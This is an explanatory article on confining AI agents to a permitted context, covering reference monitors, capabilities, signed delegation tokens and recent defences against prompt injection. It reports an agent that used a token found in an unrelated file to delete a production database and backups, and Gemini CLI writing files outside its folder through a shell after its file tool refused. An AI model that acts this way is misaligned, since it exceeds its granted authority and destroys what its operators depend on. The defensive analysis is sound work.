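# Specifying and enforcing where AI agents may operate

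## What a deployment context is

The deployment context of an AI agent is the set of users, tools, data, permissions and surroundings in which the agent operates. An organisation that deploys an agent has to describe this context precisely enough for a machine to check, and then needs a way to keep the agent inside it. Most methods for doing this are older than language models. Since the early 1970s, computer security researchers have studied how to confine a program to the actions its user may take, and engineers of automated vehicles have developed ways to describe the conditions a vehicle is designed for. Describing and enforcing the context is harder for AI agents because nobody writes out their steps in advance.

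Here, an agent is a language model in a loop that chooses and makes tool calls to carry out a task. The model by itself only produces text. An ordinary program around it, the harness, sends it the task and the results so far. The model then outputs either a final reply or a tool call, which is a request to run a named function with given arguments, such as a refund function with an order number and an amount. The harness runs the function, adds the result to the model's input and runs the model again. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* describes this loop and lists common conditions for ending it, including a final output, an error and a maximum number of turns. The model cannot change a file or a bank balance itself. The harness does that when it carries out a request, so anyone who wants to control an agent can add a check before that step.

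Every action also has a principal, the person, organisation or program on whose behalf it is taken. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines a principal as the entity to which a system grants authorisations, and therefore as the unit of accountability. When a support worker asks an agent to refund a customer, the principal could be the worker, the shop or the agent itself, and the payment system's limits will depend on which it is.

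### The five parts

An invented example, used throughout, illustrates each part of a deployment context. A shop runs a refund agent. The agent's users are signed-in support staff. Its tools read an order, issue a refund and send an email. Its data are the orders of customers in the European Union. One of its permissions allows it to issue refunds above €200 if a second employee approves. Its environment is a network closed to the internet, except for the mail that the email tool sends, and includes the state of neighbouring services, such as whether the shop's fraud check is running.

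Users, tools, data and environment can each be listed by inspection, while permissions connect them. Saltzer and Schroeder describe an airline whose reservation clerks and boarding clerks work on the same booking system. A boarding clerk may print the list of passengers on a flight. The airline may withhold that permission from a reservation clerk so that a police request for a passenger list reaches the right level of management. Both clerks use the same software and records, so a description of the context that covered only those would miss the difference in what each clerk may do.

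### Permitted, designed for, actual

An agent's context can mean three things that are easily confused. The permitted context is what the rules and access settings allow the agent to do. Design documents and test records show what its makers built and tested it to do, and engineers call the operating conditions they designed a system for its operational design domain. The actual context is the situation the agent is in at a given moment, which can be established only by observation at the time.

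Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) make a closely related distinction in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, using the example of a care robot. A caregiver tells the robot to visit three rooms before three o'clock and bring water where needed. The plan can satisfy every rule and still leave open whether "this [is] a world in which we are certified to act". One room turns out to be closed for a clinical procedure and a corridor is badly lit, so the system drops that room from the plan and caps the robot's speed. They argue that no single check can settle everything because the information arrives at different times. The rules are known before the robot looks at anything, but the lighting is known only afterwards.

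An accident at PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms, shows how the answers can differ. On 24 April 2026, according to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, the coding agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work in a staging environment, a private area for testing code, when it hit a credential mismatch. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database (2026), the agent then searched the codebase, found an access token in a file unrelated to its task, and used it to delete a storage volume at the hosting company Railway. This deleted the production database and the backups on the same volume. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, had created the token to add and remove web domains. heise online's *AI agent deletes data* quotes him as saying he had "no idea" that it also carried "blanket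 authority" over the rest of Railway's programming interface, including deletion.

In computer security, a program's authority is everything it can cause to happen, directly or through others. Here it was far wider than Crane intended, because he meant to permit only domain changes but Railway's servers accepted any request that carried the token. Cursor is a tool for writing and changing code, and staging is where such a tool can make mistakes without doing much harm, but it was one request away from live customer data. Each gap needs its own fix. A token restricted to domains would have removed the excess authority. Trials with stray credentials within reach might have shown how the agent behaves when it finds one. A check on which system a request touches, made at the moment of the request, would have caught the difference between staging and production.

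### The reference monitor and least privilege

The classic device for enforcing a permitted context is the reference monitor, a single component that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of authorised kinds of access. Anderson (1972) described it in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer and had to guard against hostile users who were authorised to log in. Anderson drew the list as a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each resource, and entries such as "read" or "write" in the cells.

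The component has to meet three requirements:

- It must be tamper-proof, since whoever can alter it can switch it off.
- It must always be invoked. If some programs may skip it, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to be tamper-proof and open to analysis themselves.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test it completely, because otherwise they have no grounds for believing that it works in every case.

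Anderson's example of failure was GCOS III, an operating system for Honeywell computers. The hardware confined each user's program to its own stretch of memory. But for input and output, the program called the operating system's supervisor, most of which ran with that confinement suspended, so the check was not always invoked. Even if the supervisor is counted as the monitor, it and its supporting software came to 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many for anyone to analyse completely. Anderson took the success of several break-in exercises as sufficient evidence that the system was not tamper-proof.

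The obvious place for an agent's monitor is between the model's request and the tool. Whether every action passes that point depends on what the tools can do. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested Google's coding agent Gemini CLI, whose file tool refuses to write outside the project folder. In all five runs with a real model, the model used a shell command to write the file outside the folder, in four of them after the file tool had refused. *Kairos* (2026) argues more generally that a defence that watches only the declared tools has to assume it is always invoked, and that it cannot control a script the agent writes and runs. The refund agent has no shell and cannot run its own code, so it is much easier to monitor than a coding agent.

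A monitor enforces whatever list it is given, even a careless one. The standard advice on what the list should contain is the principle of least privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder write that every program and user should "operate using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", because accidents and errors then do less damage and there are fewer programs to audit when a privilege may have been misused. A companion principle is to start from no access and list what the program may do. A mistake in such a list usually causes a refusal, which people notice, while a mistake in a list of prohibitions lets something through unnoticed. The PocketOS token clearly violated least privilege.

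### Why a sentence in the prompt is not a limit

The easiest way to restrict an agent is to write the restriction into its prompt, the text that the harness gives the model, such as "never refund more than €200 without approval". The model will usually comply. But if it requests a €500 refund anyway, the instruction has no further effect, and a harness without its own check will issue the refund. Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, calls this "Pretty Please" enforcement and blames it for an agent deleting a production database despite clear instructions to change nothing. Such failures don't require an attacker. Baracaldo notes that a harmless error, such as a missing file, can lead an agent to try to get around access controls. A mismatched credential had a similar effect at PocketOS.

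Li and colleagues find that a rule in the prompt fails all of Anderson's requirements. It is not always invoked, because the model may not follow it. Text planted in emails, web pages or files can override it, because these share the model's input with the rule (this attack is known as prompt injection). Its effect also depends on a neural network whose behaviour nobody can verify by inspection.

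Even if models get better at following instructions, a rule obeyed 99% of the time may be good enough for honest mistakes but not against an attacker, who can look for the remaining 1%, as *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) points out. The alternative is to leave the model out of the trusted computing base, the components that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) reports that, with a monitor in place, 2 of 156 attacks succeeded against one small open model and 12 of 156 against a larger one. All the successful attacks belonged to a single task, in which the harmful action was a falsification that the policy (the rules for which actions are allowed under which conditions) had no way to exclude. Although the success rate varied with the model, the set of attacks that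 could succeed at all did not, and one can write down that set before choosing a model.

Prompts are still useful because they guide the model towards plans that the monitor will accept, and because some requirements can only be stated in a prompt. Baracaldo's example is a ban on flattering the user, which can be tested only statistically, not exactly. By contrast, a few lines of code can check a €200 limit.

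### Agents without a fixed purpose

Applying least privilege requires knowing what job the software will do. Christodorescu and colleagues describe how an Android developer, who has built an app for a fixed set of tasks, selects its permissions from a list, and how an analyst can compare them with the code. A general-purpose agent has neither a developer with one task in mind nor a fixed program to analyse, and the permissions it needs can change from one request to the next. If a user asks it to comment on issue 745 in a software project, it needs only to open that page and write in the comment box. If the same user then asks it to summarise the issue, it should no longer be able to write.

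*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) makes the same point about deleting email, which may be right or wrong depending on the message, the account and whether the user wants to clear out junk or destroy something sensitive. Any rule fixed in advance for such an agent has to be either too loose or too strict. For example, a user needs a payment tool to repay a friend, but the same tool exposes the user to theft while the agent summarises an inbox. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to argue for writing a new policy for each task.

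### The refund agent's rules

The invented refund agent avoids this problem by having one job, so its owner can write the rules beforehand. There are five:

1. Refunds above €200 need approval by a second employee.
2. Nothing derived from card data may be emailed outside.
3. While the fraud-check service is down, no refund may exceed €50.
4. Refunds total at most €1,000 a day.
5. A refund may follow only after the agent has read its order, and may not exceed the sum paid.

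None of these rules fits into a cell of Anderson's table, where the entry for the refund tool would be either "use" or nothing. But people have wanted such rules for a long time. Saltzer and Schroeder mention a file that people may open only on weekdays between nine and four, and another that users may change only if two of them agree, which is nearly the same as Rule 1. They also describe a system that labelled each new file with the highest secrecy level among its inputs, an early version of what Rule 2 requires.

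Suppose the agent asks to refund €120 on a certain order. The amount is below €200, so Rule 1 does not require approval, and Rule 2 concerns email. If the fraud check is down, Rule 3 forbids the refund. If the shop has already refunded €900 that day, Rule 4 forbids it, since the total would reach €1,020. If the agent has not read the order, or the customer paid only €90, Rule 5 forbids it. The tool call is identical in all these cases, so a monitor that receives only the call cannot distinguish them. It also needs the state of another service, a running total, and a record of what the agent has read and the results returned.

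## Capabilities as permissions the agent holds

Anderson's table of programs and resources is known as an access matrix, and Lampson (1971), in *Protection*, had described it a year earlier. With two more invented programs, the refund agent's shop might have this matrix:

| | Orders | Refund tool | Email tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund agent | read | use | use |
| Sales report | read | | |
| Warehouse system | read, write | | use |

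Most cells of a real matrix are empty, so systems store it in pieces. A system can keep each column with its resource. The refund tool then has a list with one entry, "refund agent: use", and the system checks every caller against it. This is an access control list, and ordinary file permissions work this way. A system can instead keep each row with its program. The agent then has a list of its permissions, which are to read orders and use the refund and email tools. Each entry is a capability, and the whole row is a capability list.

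The two contain the same information, but *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) argues that many people are wrong to regard them as equivalent, because the matrix is only a snapshot and a security system also needs rules for changing it. Lampson did give such rules, though most people remember only the matrix. For example, a program may copy one of its entries into another row if the entry has a "copy flag", and the owner of a resource may add entries to that resource's column.

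In practice the rules differ a lot. Whoever edits an access control list has to know the name of everything on it, which is manageable for employees but awkward for programs that start and stop all day. The lists therefore usually name user accounts, and every program running under an account gets the same access. With capabilities, a program can start another program and pass it some of its own permissions. The shop could start a new refund agent for each complaint, with access to one order, without an administrator having to create an account for it.

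### From rows to references

The row reading doesn't specify how a program uses its entries. Suppose the agent asks for a refund on order 5512 and the system searches the agent's row for an entry that allows it. The agent has named a resource without choosing a permission. Miller and colleagues use the term "ambient authority" for authority that a program exercises without selecting it. On Unix, for instance, a program asks to open a file by name, and whether the request succeeds depends on the account the program runs under.

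An object capability makes the search unnecessary. It is a reference to a resource, much like a variable that points to an object in a program, and a program can act on the resource only by sending a request through such a reference. A program without a reference to order 5512 cannot request any action on it. The idea goes back to a 1966 design for computers shared by several users, in which each computation had a list of capabilities and used one by giving its position in the list.

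Two Unix commands show the difference in Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained* (2003). The command `cp foo.txt bar.txt` copies one file to another. The copying program receives two names, and since the user could have typed any names, it needs permission to open every file the user can open. The command `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt` has the same result, but here the command interpreter opens both files first and passes them on as two numbered connections. These are all the program needs. (On current systems it runs with the user's full authority anyway.)

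Since a language model only produces text, the harness has to hold the model's references. It keeps a table of them for each agent and tells the model that, say, entry 1 is the order under discussion. To act on that order, the model puts the number 1 in its tool call, and the harness looks it up in that agent's table. An order number copied from a customer's email is not an entry in the table, so the model can't use it to access an order.

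### The confused deputy

The best-known argument for joining names and permissions comes from an accident that Hardy described in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). It happened about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

1. Customers could run a compiler, which Tymshare kept in a directory called SYSX. They could also name a file to receive its debugging output.
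2. Tymshare wanted statistics on which language features people used. It changed the compiler to write them to a file in SYSX, and gave the compiler a licence to write files in that directory.
3. The company's billing file, BILL, was in the same directory.
4. A customer learned the name of the billing file and entered it as the destination for debugging output.
5. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which saw that the compiler had a licence for SYSX and allowed the write. The billing information was lost.

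The customer had no right to write to BILL, but the compiler did. Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because it acted for two parties, with authority from each, and could not specify which authority it was using. A check inside the compiler wouldn't have helped much. It could not reject all files in other directories, because customers had good reasons to send output there. It could have rejected BILL by name, but SYSX contained other sensitive files, and someone would have had to update the compiler whenever the company added one.

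Tymshare then added a system call that let a program choose between its own authority and its user's. This worked for the compiler, but some applications needed more than two authorities, and things other than files also needed protection. By the time Hardy last wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

With capabilities, the compiler starts with a reference to the statistics file and writes its statistics there. A customer who wants debugging output passes the compiler a reference to a file, and the compiler writes the output there. The customer has no reference to BILL, so they cannot pass one to the compiler.

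A refund agent can easily become a confused deputy. Suppose its refund tool accepts any order number and uses the shop's authority over all orders. A customer then only has to write an email that persuades the model to put a different number in the call. This attack fails if the harness has given the agent a reference only to this customer's order. But an agent that legitimately holds references to two orders may still be persuaded to refund the wrong one. Miller and colleagues similarly concede that no security model can stop people from writing bad programs.

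### How a program comes to hold a reference

Capabilities would be useless if programs could pick them up anywhere. In the object-capability model there are only four ways to obtain a reference:

- **Initial conditions.** Some references exist when the system starts. The shop's harness starts with one to the payment service.
- **Parenthood.** Whoever creates an object receives the only reference to it.
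- **Endowment.** The creator can give a new object some of its own references at birth.
- **Introduction.** A program that holds references to two objects can send one of them a message containing the reference to the other.

Miller and Shapiro summarise the consequence as "only connectivity begets connectivity". If no chain of references links two groups of objects, nothing that either group does can create one. An analyst can therefore find an upper limit on what the agent could ever reach by drawing the objects as points and the references as arrows, then following the arrows from the agent. The analyst can do this without knowing how the model will behave.

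This limit is often far too high because it ignores what the objects along the way do. Miller and Shapiro therefore distinguish a program's authority from its permissions, which cover only the objects it can call directly. An agent might have permission to call a small program that calls the payment service. The agent's authority over payments then depends on what that program lets through.

### A refund object with a limit and a switch

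A small program of this kind can enforce the agent's €200 limit. In simplified code, the harness contains:

```
make_refund(payments, order, limit):
    left = limit
    on = true

    refund(amount):
        if not on or amount <= 0 or amount > left: reject
        left = left - amount
        payments.refund(order, amount)

    switch_off():
        on = false

    return refund, switch_off
```

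When a support worker opens a complaint, the harness calls `make_refund` with the payment service, the customer's order and a limit of €200. It gets back two references, gives `refund` to the agent and keeps `switch_off`. The agent can choose the amount but not the order. It cannot get around the limit by splitting a €500 refund into three payments, because the refund object subtracts each payment from the remaining limit. The agent holds no reference that allows a €350 refund until a second employee approves one. The harness then switches off the first object and makes another with the higher limit.

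This is attenuation, which means deriving a weaker permission from a stronger one. It can be repeated any number of times. To give a helper agent a limit of €50, the harness wraps `refund` in a second object with its own check, and every request from the helper has to pass both checks. A wrapper cannot add authority that the object inside it lacks. The 1966 design already had a simple version of this, in which a computation could pass on restricted access to a stretch of memory, such as permission only to execute it, but no more access than it had itself.

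The limit holds only if the agent cannot read the object's private state. If it could read the variable `payments`, it could call the payment service directly. Miller and Shapiro therefore require that programs cannot forge references, read another object's private state or communicate through shared global variables. C++ does not meet these requirements because it lets a program turn a number into a pointer, and Java does not because it allows shared global variables. For the refund agent, the boundary between the model and the harness is enough because the agent cannot run its own code. An agent that writes and runs programs needs a language that meets these requirements or a separate process.

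The second reference, `switch_off`, answers an old objection that nobody can take a capability away from a program that already holds it. Miller and colleagues quote researchers who still concluded in 2001 that revocation was infeasible, although David Redell had described a method in 1974. The owner hands out a reference to a go-between, which forwards requests until the owner tells it to stop. The agent then still holds its reference to `refund`, but the reference no longer works for the agent or for any helper the agent gave it to. The harness has to set up the go-between in advance, because it can't insert one after giving away a direct reference to the payment service.

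In a mailing-list message quoted by Frantz (2015), in a thread named after the paper, Jerry Leichter wrote that Miller and colleagues' *Capability Myths Demolished* "cheats a bit" because it answers complaints about capabilities by extending the model. This seems unfair in the case of revocation, which Miller and Shapiro build entirely from functions that the 1966 design already had.

### Whether capabilities can be confined

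The other standard objection is that a holder can pass a capability to anyone, so nobody can say where it will end up. W. E. Boebert gave the most influential version in 1984, and Miller and colleagues go through it in detail. In this version, a system has a secret level and a public level. Secret programs may read public files but not write to them, since they could otherwise leak secrets. Public programs may write to public files. A public program takes its capability to write to a public file and stores the capability in that file. A secret program reads the file, finds the capability, and can then use it to copy secrets into the file.

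The attack works only if programs can store capabilities wherever they can store data. Nearly all capability systems keep the two separate, so reading data from a file and taking a capability out of it are different operations with different permissions. If the system allows only data to cross between the levels, the secret program never receives the capability. Miller and colleagues also cite a formal proof that any system with independent controls on transferring data and transferring capabilities can enforce confinement. In such a system, a program can pass a capability only to something it already has a reference to.

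This distinction matters a great deal for language models because everything they read and write is text. An access token is a capability in the form of text, so anyone who sees the text can use it. At PocketOS, the agent obtained one just by reading a file. Signed tokens can carry restrictions that limit the damage. An entry number in the harness's table is harmless by comparison, because someone who reads "entry 1" in an email from the refund agent gains no access from it.

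But even a perfectly confined agent can leak data. The refund agent needs to read orders and send emails, and neither reference stops it from copying a card number from an order into an email. To prevent that, a system has to control which references a piece of code may use while it handles the card number.

### TACIT: checking capabilities before the code runs

TACIT, short for Tracked Agent Capabilities In Types, does this for agents that write code. In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built it on Scala 3, a programming language whose compiler has an experimental feature for tracking capabilities. The agent sends short Scala programs to a server instead of calling its tools one by one. The server compiles the programs and runs only those that pass the compiler's checks. The programs can reach files, other programs and the network only through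 a small library.

**Capture sets.** In most languages, a function's type specifies its inputs and outputs. In TACIT, it also lists the capabilities the function may use, called its capture set. A function that takes a text and writes it to a file `log` has the capture set `{log}`. A function with an empty capture set is pure, meaning it can compute a result but cannot write, send or print anything. The compiler usually infers the sets, and it rejects code that uses a capability missing from its type.

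**The Classified wrapper.** Files in folders that the operator has marked as secret reach the agent's program inside a wrapper called `Classified`. The program can transform the contents with the wrapper's `map` function, but `map` accepts only pure functions:

```
secret.map(text => text.toUpperCase)    // accepted
secret.map(text => log.write(text))     // rejected: uses log
```

The result is wrapped again, so everything computed from a secret remains secret, even its length. If the agent prints a wrapped value, the user sees the contents on a separate channel, while the model receives only a row of asterisks. For language tasks, such as summarising a secret report, the program can send wrapped text to a second, trusted model, and the answer also comes back wrapped. Wrapping card data this way would satisfy the shop's Rule 2, because the refund agent could not put anything derived from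 the data into an ordinary email.

**Scoped lifetimes.** To use files, a program requests access to a folder and supplies a block of code that runs with that access. The access ends with the block. A program might try to keep it by returning a function that opens a file later, but that function's capture set would contain the expired capability, and the compiler does not allow this in the block's result. This check needs no switch like the one in the refund object, but it works only when the programmer can mark in the code where access ends. A shop that wants to stop an agent halfway through still needs the switch.

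Capabilities would not restrict the agent if it could tell the compiler to ignore them. TACIT therefore compiles the agent's code in a "safe mode" that forbids unchecked type conversions, run-time inspection of objects and similar loopholes.

Odersky and colleagues treat the cloud-hosted model, all the code it writes and all the outside text it reads as potentially malicious. They trust the Scala compiler, the library, the system that runs the compiled code and the second model, if there is one. The shared part of the library has only about 1,000 lines, but the compiler is a large program and hardly meets Anderson's demand for a component small enough to analyse completely. The basic type system has computer-checked proofs, but there is not yet a corresponding proof for safe mode.

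### How TACIT performed

For the main safety test, Odersky and colleagues prepared a software project with a folder of API keys, a database and confidential documents. They paired each of 12 ordinary tasks with 10 prompt injections, for 120 trials, and added 11 requests in which the user tried to extract secrets, either directly or by posing as someone with authority. Two models each ran all 131 trials twice, once with the secrets in the wrapper and once with them in plain text. A trial counted as a leak if secret content appeared in the agent's output.

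| Model | Secrets | Leaks with injections (of 120) | Leaks on malicious requests (of 11) | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | wrapped | 0 | 0 | 99.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | plain | 0 | 2 | 83.3% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | wrapped | 0 | 0 | 90.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | plain | 3 | 8 | 88.3% |

The zeros are expected from the design, so these trials mainly test whether the implementation has flaws. The plain-text rows are more informative about the models. Sonnet resisted every injection, while MiniMax leaked secrets in 8 of the 11 malicious requests, so protection depends heavily on the choice of model without other safeguards. Sonnet's lower completion rate with plain text may be due to the set-up, since it often ran out of time or turns and sometimes stopped to warn the user about an injection.

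Results on AgentDojo, a public benchmark for prompt injection, were similar for safety but weaker for usefulness. Over 1,926 attack trials with two models, one attack was counted as a success, because the agent booked the right hotel but quoted a review that recommended another. Odersky and colleagues reasonably regard this as a flaw in the scoring, since the user was allowed to see the reviews. They describe the share of tasks completed as comparable to published figures for CaMeL, an earlier defence whose "capabilities" are labels on data. With Gemini 2.5 Pro that is roughly right, apart from travel tasks, where CaMeL almost always failed. With o4-mini, however, TACIT completed 53% of office tasks against CaMeL's 81%, and 48% of tasks in the chat program Slack against 69%. One likely reason is that emails, files and messages all arrived in the wrapper, so the agent had to write programs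 for text it could not see.

The models had little trouble writing Scala. On τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline and a shop, three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher with Scala programs than with ordinary tool calls. On 300 software repair tasks from SWE-bench Lite, MiniMax's score dropped slightly, from 43.3% to 41.7%. In τ²-bench, the compiler rejected at most 8% of the programs, and the models usually fixed them in one or two attempts. But these tests provide little evidence about limits on actions. The airline's cancellation function takes a reservation number as plain text, so an agent that learns the number of someone else's reservation can name that reservation, just as Tymshare's customer could name the billing file.

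TACIT also does not try to stop some leaks. For example, a program could reveal a secret bit by bit through the time it takes to run. If the agent is allowed to start other programs, the compiler cannot check what they do, so the operator has to rely on a list of permitted commands and preferably a sandbox. Code that passes every check may still do the wrong thing, such as refunding €20 to a customer who was owed €120.

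### What a reference leaves out

Other systems check capabilities only while the agent runs. In *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026), a capability is a record of a resource, the permitted operations, an optional expiry date and number of uses, and the grant it derives from. The runtime looks for a matching record whenever the agent tries to act, so these capabilities are closer to Lampson's rows than to object references. An agent can acquire new tools while it works, but seeing a tool does not give it permission to use it. In Zhang's tests, the system completed all 33 tasks, with 0 out of 119 for both unauthorised effects and wrongful refusals.

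In Agent libOS, an agent must hold a capability for an action, but the action must also fall within the limits of the current task and the remaining budget, and a policy or a person has to allow it. Human approval and a capability cannot substitute for each other. The separation makes sense because a capability only establishes that its holder may make a certain request. It contains no information about the time of day, the refunds other agents have issued since the morning, or whether the fraud check is running.

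Suppose the harness creates a refund object with a limit of €200 at ten o'clock, and the fraud check stops working at five past. Rule 3 now limits refunds to €50, but the object will still pay out €200. The harness could disable the object if it is notified of the failure. Or it could give each refund object a reference to the fraud check, so that the object checks its status before every payment. That works, but the rule is then part of the refund object's code, and the shop has to repeat it in every other object that can move money. A manager who wants to know what agents may do during an outage would have to read all of that code. Policy languages such as Cedar instead keep the conditions in separate rules, which people can read and edit without changing the tools.

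## Passing authority from users to agents and between agents

In the refund example, the harness gave the agent its references. The authority behind them came from the support worker who opened the complaint, and the agent may pass part of that authority to a second agent. At each step, someone has to decide how much authority to pass on and to whom the next action will be attributed.

### Impersonation and delegation

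An agent can act for a user by impersonation or delegation. Under impersonation, it uses the user's login, so its requests to services identify only the user. Under delegation, it has its own identity and a separate grant, which names both the user and the agent and normally allows less than the user could do.

Impersonation is easier to set up. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post by two specialists at the US standards agency, describes people giving agents their personal and work passwords, and developers running agents under their own accounts. The agent then has all of its user's permissions, and nobody can tell afterwards which actions were the agent's and which were the user's. If Ines, a support worker, lends the refund agent her login and it issues a wrongful refund, the shop's records will show that Ines issued it. If a colleague also lends the agent a login, Rule 1 fails too, because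 the agent can supply the second employee's approval itself.

With delegation, the log would read "refund agent, for Ines", and the shop could withdraw the agent's grant without locking Ines out.

### Adding restrictions to a signed token

An object reference is unforgeable only inside the system that keeps it. Between separate machines, a grant has to be sent as data, usually as a token signed by the issuing service. To pass on a weaker version, the holder normally has to ask that service for a new token. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) introduced a token that any holder can restrict without contacting the service.

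The design relies on HMAC, a function that turns a secret key and a message into a short code. Without the key, nobody can feasibly compute the code, and the code does not reveal the key. Suppose all the shop's tool calls pass through a gateway that holds a root key `K`. To issue a macaroon with two restrictions, or caveats, it picks a random identifier `id` and computes:

```
s0 = HMAC(K,  id)
s1 = HMAC(s0, "order = 5512")
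s2 = HMAC(s1, "refund <= 200")
```

Each code is the key for the next line. The finished macaroon contains `id`, the two caveats and only the last code, `s2`. To add a time limit, its holder computes `s3 = HMAC(s2, "time < 14:00")` and passes on the longer list with `s3` in place of `s2`. The recipient cannot remove the time limit, because that requires `s2`, and recovering `s2` from `s3` would require reversing HMAC. Deleting an earlier caveat doesn't work either, because it changes every code after it.

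When a request arrives, the gateway recomputes the chain from `K` and compares the last code with the one in the macaroon. It then checks that the request satisfies every caveat. Adding "refund <= 500" to this macaroon would therefore not raise the refund limit, because the €200 limit still applies. López-Alt (2013) analysed the cryptography formally in *Cryptographic Security of Macaroon Authorization Credentials*, and Birgisson and colleagues credit her with complete security proofs for three versions.

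A caveat can also require proof from another service. Whoever adds the caveat creates a fresh key and encrypts it twice, once for the other service and once for the gateway. The other service checks its condition and uses the key to sign a proof, which may expire within seconds. To help with Rule 3, the shop could issue one macaroon for refunds up to €50 and another for refunds up to €200 that also needs a fresh proof from the fraud check. While the fraud check is down, nobody can obtain the proof, so only refunds up to €50 go through.

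Macaroons have two notable weaknesses. A service needs the root key to verify a macaroon, and that same key lets anyone who has it forge one. Macaroons are also bearer tokens, so anyone who obtains one can use it unless a caveat ties it to something like a network address.

### One grant, three holders

Suppose Ines opens the complaint about order 5512 at one o'clock, and the refund agent later has a second agent draft an apology. The harness keeps the tokens and adds the caveats, so neither model receives a code. The entries marked "log" are notes that the gateway always accepts and copies into its records.

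| Holder | Caveats added | Authority left |
|---|---|---|
| Ines | log: Ines; time < 18:00 | all support tools until the end of her shift |
| Refund agent | log: refund agent; order = 5512; refund <= 200; time < 14:00 | reading and refunding this order, and emails about it |
| Drafting agent | log: drafting agent; tool = draft_email; time < 13:10 | drafts about this order for a few minutes |

If text in the customer's complaint leads the drafting agent to request a refund, the gateway refuses the request because it fails the caveat on tools, and records all three names. But the refund agent could still split a €500 refund into three payments, each of which satisfies "refund <= 200". The gateway checks caveats against one request at a time, so it also has to keep a running total, as the refund object did.

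### AGENTCAP's tokens

Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, combine a signed token for each tool call with a count of how often the agent may use it. The token has thirteen fields:

τ = ⟨j, u, a, r, i, s, θ, q, e, b, P, G, ρ⟩

They are the token's identifier *j*, the agent *u*, the action *a*, the resource *r*, the agent's declared purpose *i*, the session *s*, a score θ for the agent's past behaviour, the issue time *q*, the expiry time *e*, the call budget *b*, the prerequisites *P*, the groups for forbidden combinations *G*, and a pointer ρ to the audit record.

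A policy engine outside the model issues the token, and a gateway checks it before the tool runs. For each capability listed in *P*, the agent must already hold a valid token in the same session. The shop could make reading an order a prerequisite for refunds, which comes close to Rule 5, but a token for reading shows only that the engine allowed the agent to read, not how much the customer paid. *G* stops an agent from holding certain capabilities together, such as access to sensitive data and a channel to the outside.

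The two fields can conflict. Suresh and Gao wrote a program that checks policies before deployment. When they ran it on a customer-service policy with eight capabilities, they found that no agent could ever obtain permission to delete a customer, because the prerequisite and the exclusion rule contradicted each other.

An agent may delegate a token to another agent in the same session. Delegated tokens also record a depth *d*, the number of further delegations allowed. With a prime for the child's values, the child must satisfy:

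a′ = a,  r′ = r,  b′ ≤ b,  e′ ≤ e,  d′ < d

A child token has the same action and resource as its parent, so the refund agent cannot turn a refund token into a drafting token. To delegate drafting, it needs its own drafting token and passes on a child of that token.

The last condition makes every chain end. Depth is a whole number that cannot fall below zero, so from a depth of 3 the longest chain goes to 2, 1 and 0, and the agent at the end cannot delegate. If the rule were d′ ≤ d, all five values could stay the same at every step, and two agents could hand a task back and forth until the token expired. Limiting the chain's length also keeps verification fast, because the gateway checks every link back to the original token. Checking a chain of three took about 0.15 milliseconds.

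The depth doesn't limit how many children a token has. A parent with a budget of three calls could give two helpers three calls each without breaking any of the five conditions. A shop that wants to limit the total number of calls therefore needs a shared count.

On AgentDojo, AGENTCAP cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 33% to zero with GPT-5.4 and from 46% to 5% with GPT-4o. Without attacks, task completion fell by 7.2 percentage points with GPT-5.4 and 3.1 with GPT-4o. These results are good, but they mostly reflect the checks on single tool calls. The direct evidence on delegation is that AGENTCAP rejected all nine attempts to widen delegated authority or reuse it in an unrelated session.

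### Stolen tokens and hijacked helpers

Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, assume that an attacker controls everything an agent's model outputs. They test four threats:

1. An agent becomes a confused deputy and uses its legitimate authority for the attacker.
2. Someone steals a token and uses it from elsewhere.
3. Injected text leads an agent to acquire or use permissions its task does not need.
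4. An attacker takes over a sub-agent that holds more authority than its job requires.

The baseline gives every agent the same broad credential and lets the model decide what is allowed, and all four attacks succeeded against it. The alternative is a broker, a program that issues a new token at each delegation. The new token is narrower and short-lived, and works only with the receiving program's cryptographic identity. The broker blocked all four attacks and rejected 200,000 forged tokens. In 2,000 random scenarios, a hijacked sub-agent could perform an average of 1.5 of 8,100 actions, compared with all 8,100 under the baseline.

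Most of this follows from the set-up, because the baseline has no outside check and the broker permits only what someone delegated. The broker is an unreleased program of about 160 lines, tested without a live model, and the company behind the work sells a product built on the same principles. Dantuluri and Sundi confirm that the broker cannot stop an attacker who presents the victim's identity along with the stolen token. Their survey of existing software is more informative. They ran LangGraph and inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and found that none of these three widely used agent-building toolkits limits delegated authority by default.

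### A limit on what narrowing can achieve

Even a narrow grant of authority leaves the agent free to choose what it writes. *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) proves that this freedom matters whenever outsiders can read the result.

In DelegateGuard, a grant lists its holder, a purpose, labels for the kinds of data the holder may move, the permitted operations and destinations, and the remaining delegation depth. A child grant cannot add to any of these. Revoking a grant also revokes everything derived from it, so a helper that resumes after the user cancels the task can no longer act. In tests, DelegateGuard blocked five such late actions and five attempts to send the wrong kind of data to an allowed destination, while a plain list of allowed destinations let all ten through.

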